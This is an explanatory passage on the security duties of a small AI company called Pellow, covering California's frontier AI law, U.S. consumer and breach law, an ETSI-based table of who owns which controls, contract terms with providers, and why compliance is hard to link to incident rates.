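California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls, so these developers mainly have to explain their own plan and follow it. All covered developers have to report critical safety incidents to the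 state, normally within 15 days.

Pellow is far too small for that law to apply. The Federal Trade Commission can still use general consumer law to act against companies that mislead customers about security or protect personal data poorly. Every state also requires companies to notify people about certain data breaches. Many of these state laws cover items such as bank details or identity numbers, so a leak of one customer's address through Pellow's assistant might not require notification.

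An export-control order, such as the one against Anthropic in June, can cut off customers' access to a model, but it doesn't specify how they should secure the models they still use.

### Who does what for Pellow

The table uses ETSI's standard to divide Pellow's main controls. Two additions, marked "advised", come from ETSI's guide. Controls marked "required" are required only of companies that choose to follow the standard.

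| Control | Pellow | API provider | Marketplace | Author of the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of model files | Required if it gives its model to others | Advised when a partner hosts the model | No duty named | Required |
| Security tests | Required before launch | Required before release | Only for systems it develops or runs | Required before release |
| Limits on API requests | Advised for its chatbot | Required | Only for an API to its own models | Only if it also offers an API |
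| Minimum permissions for the assistant | Required | Only for systems it connects | No duty named | No duty for Pellow's tools |
| Logs of user and system actions | Required | Required for its service | Only for systems it runs | No duty for Pellow's copy |
| Help with testing model changes | Receives it | Recommended | No duty named | Recommended |
| Secure deletion at retirement | Required | Required for its own systems | Only for systems it runs | Required for its own copies |
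| Scanning of uploaded models | Required to assess the risk of what it downloads | No duty named | No duty named | Required to test its own model |
| Checks on publishers' identities | Required to do due diligence | No duty named | No duty named | No duty named |
| Retirement of abandoned names | No duty named | No duty named | No duty named | No duty named |

In the last three rows, Pellow has to protect itself from problems that Hugging Face could reduce for everyone. Hugging Face scans uploads and verifies some publishers, but it does so voluntarily.

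Contracts can fill some of the other gaps. ETSI recommends that companies make sure their agreements with cloud providers support the standard's requirements. In one example in ETSI's guide, a chatbot developer changes model provider because the first refused to include contract terms on encryption, data retention and training on customer data. Pellow could ask its API provider for similar terms, though a small customer may have to accept the provider's usual contract and has even less room to bargain over a free download.

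### Compliance and incidents

Meeting a standard doesn't prove that a company will have fewer incidents. ETSI's standard includes no estimate of how much each provision reduces attacks, and RAND bases its ranking on lists of threats rather than incident counts. Following similar companies before and after they adopted the same controls would be a better test. It could still mislead, because a company that starts keeping and reading logs will discover attacks it would previously have missed, so its recorded incidents could rise even if its losses fell.

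The EU's high-risk duties can't yet provide such a test. They don't start to apply until December 2027.
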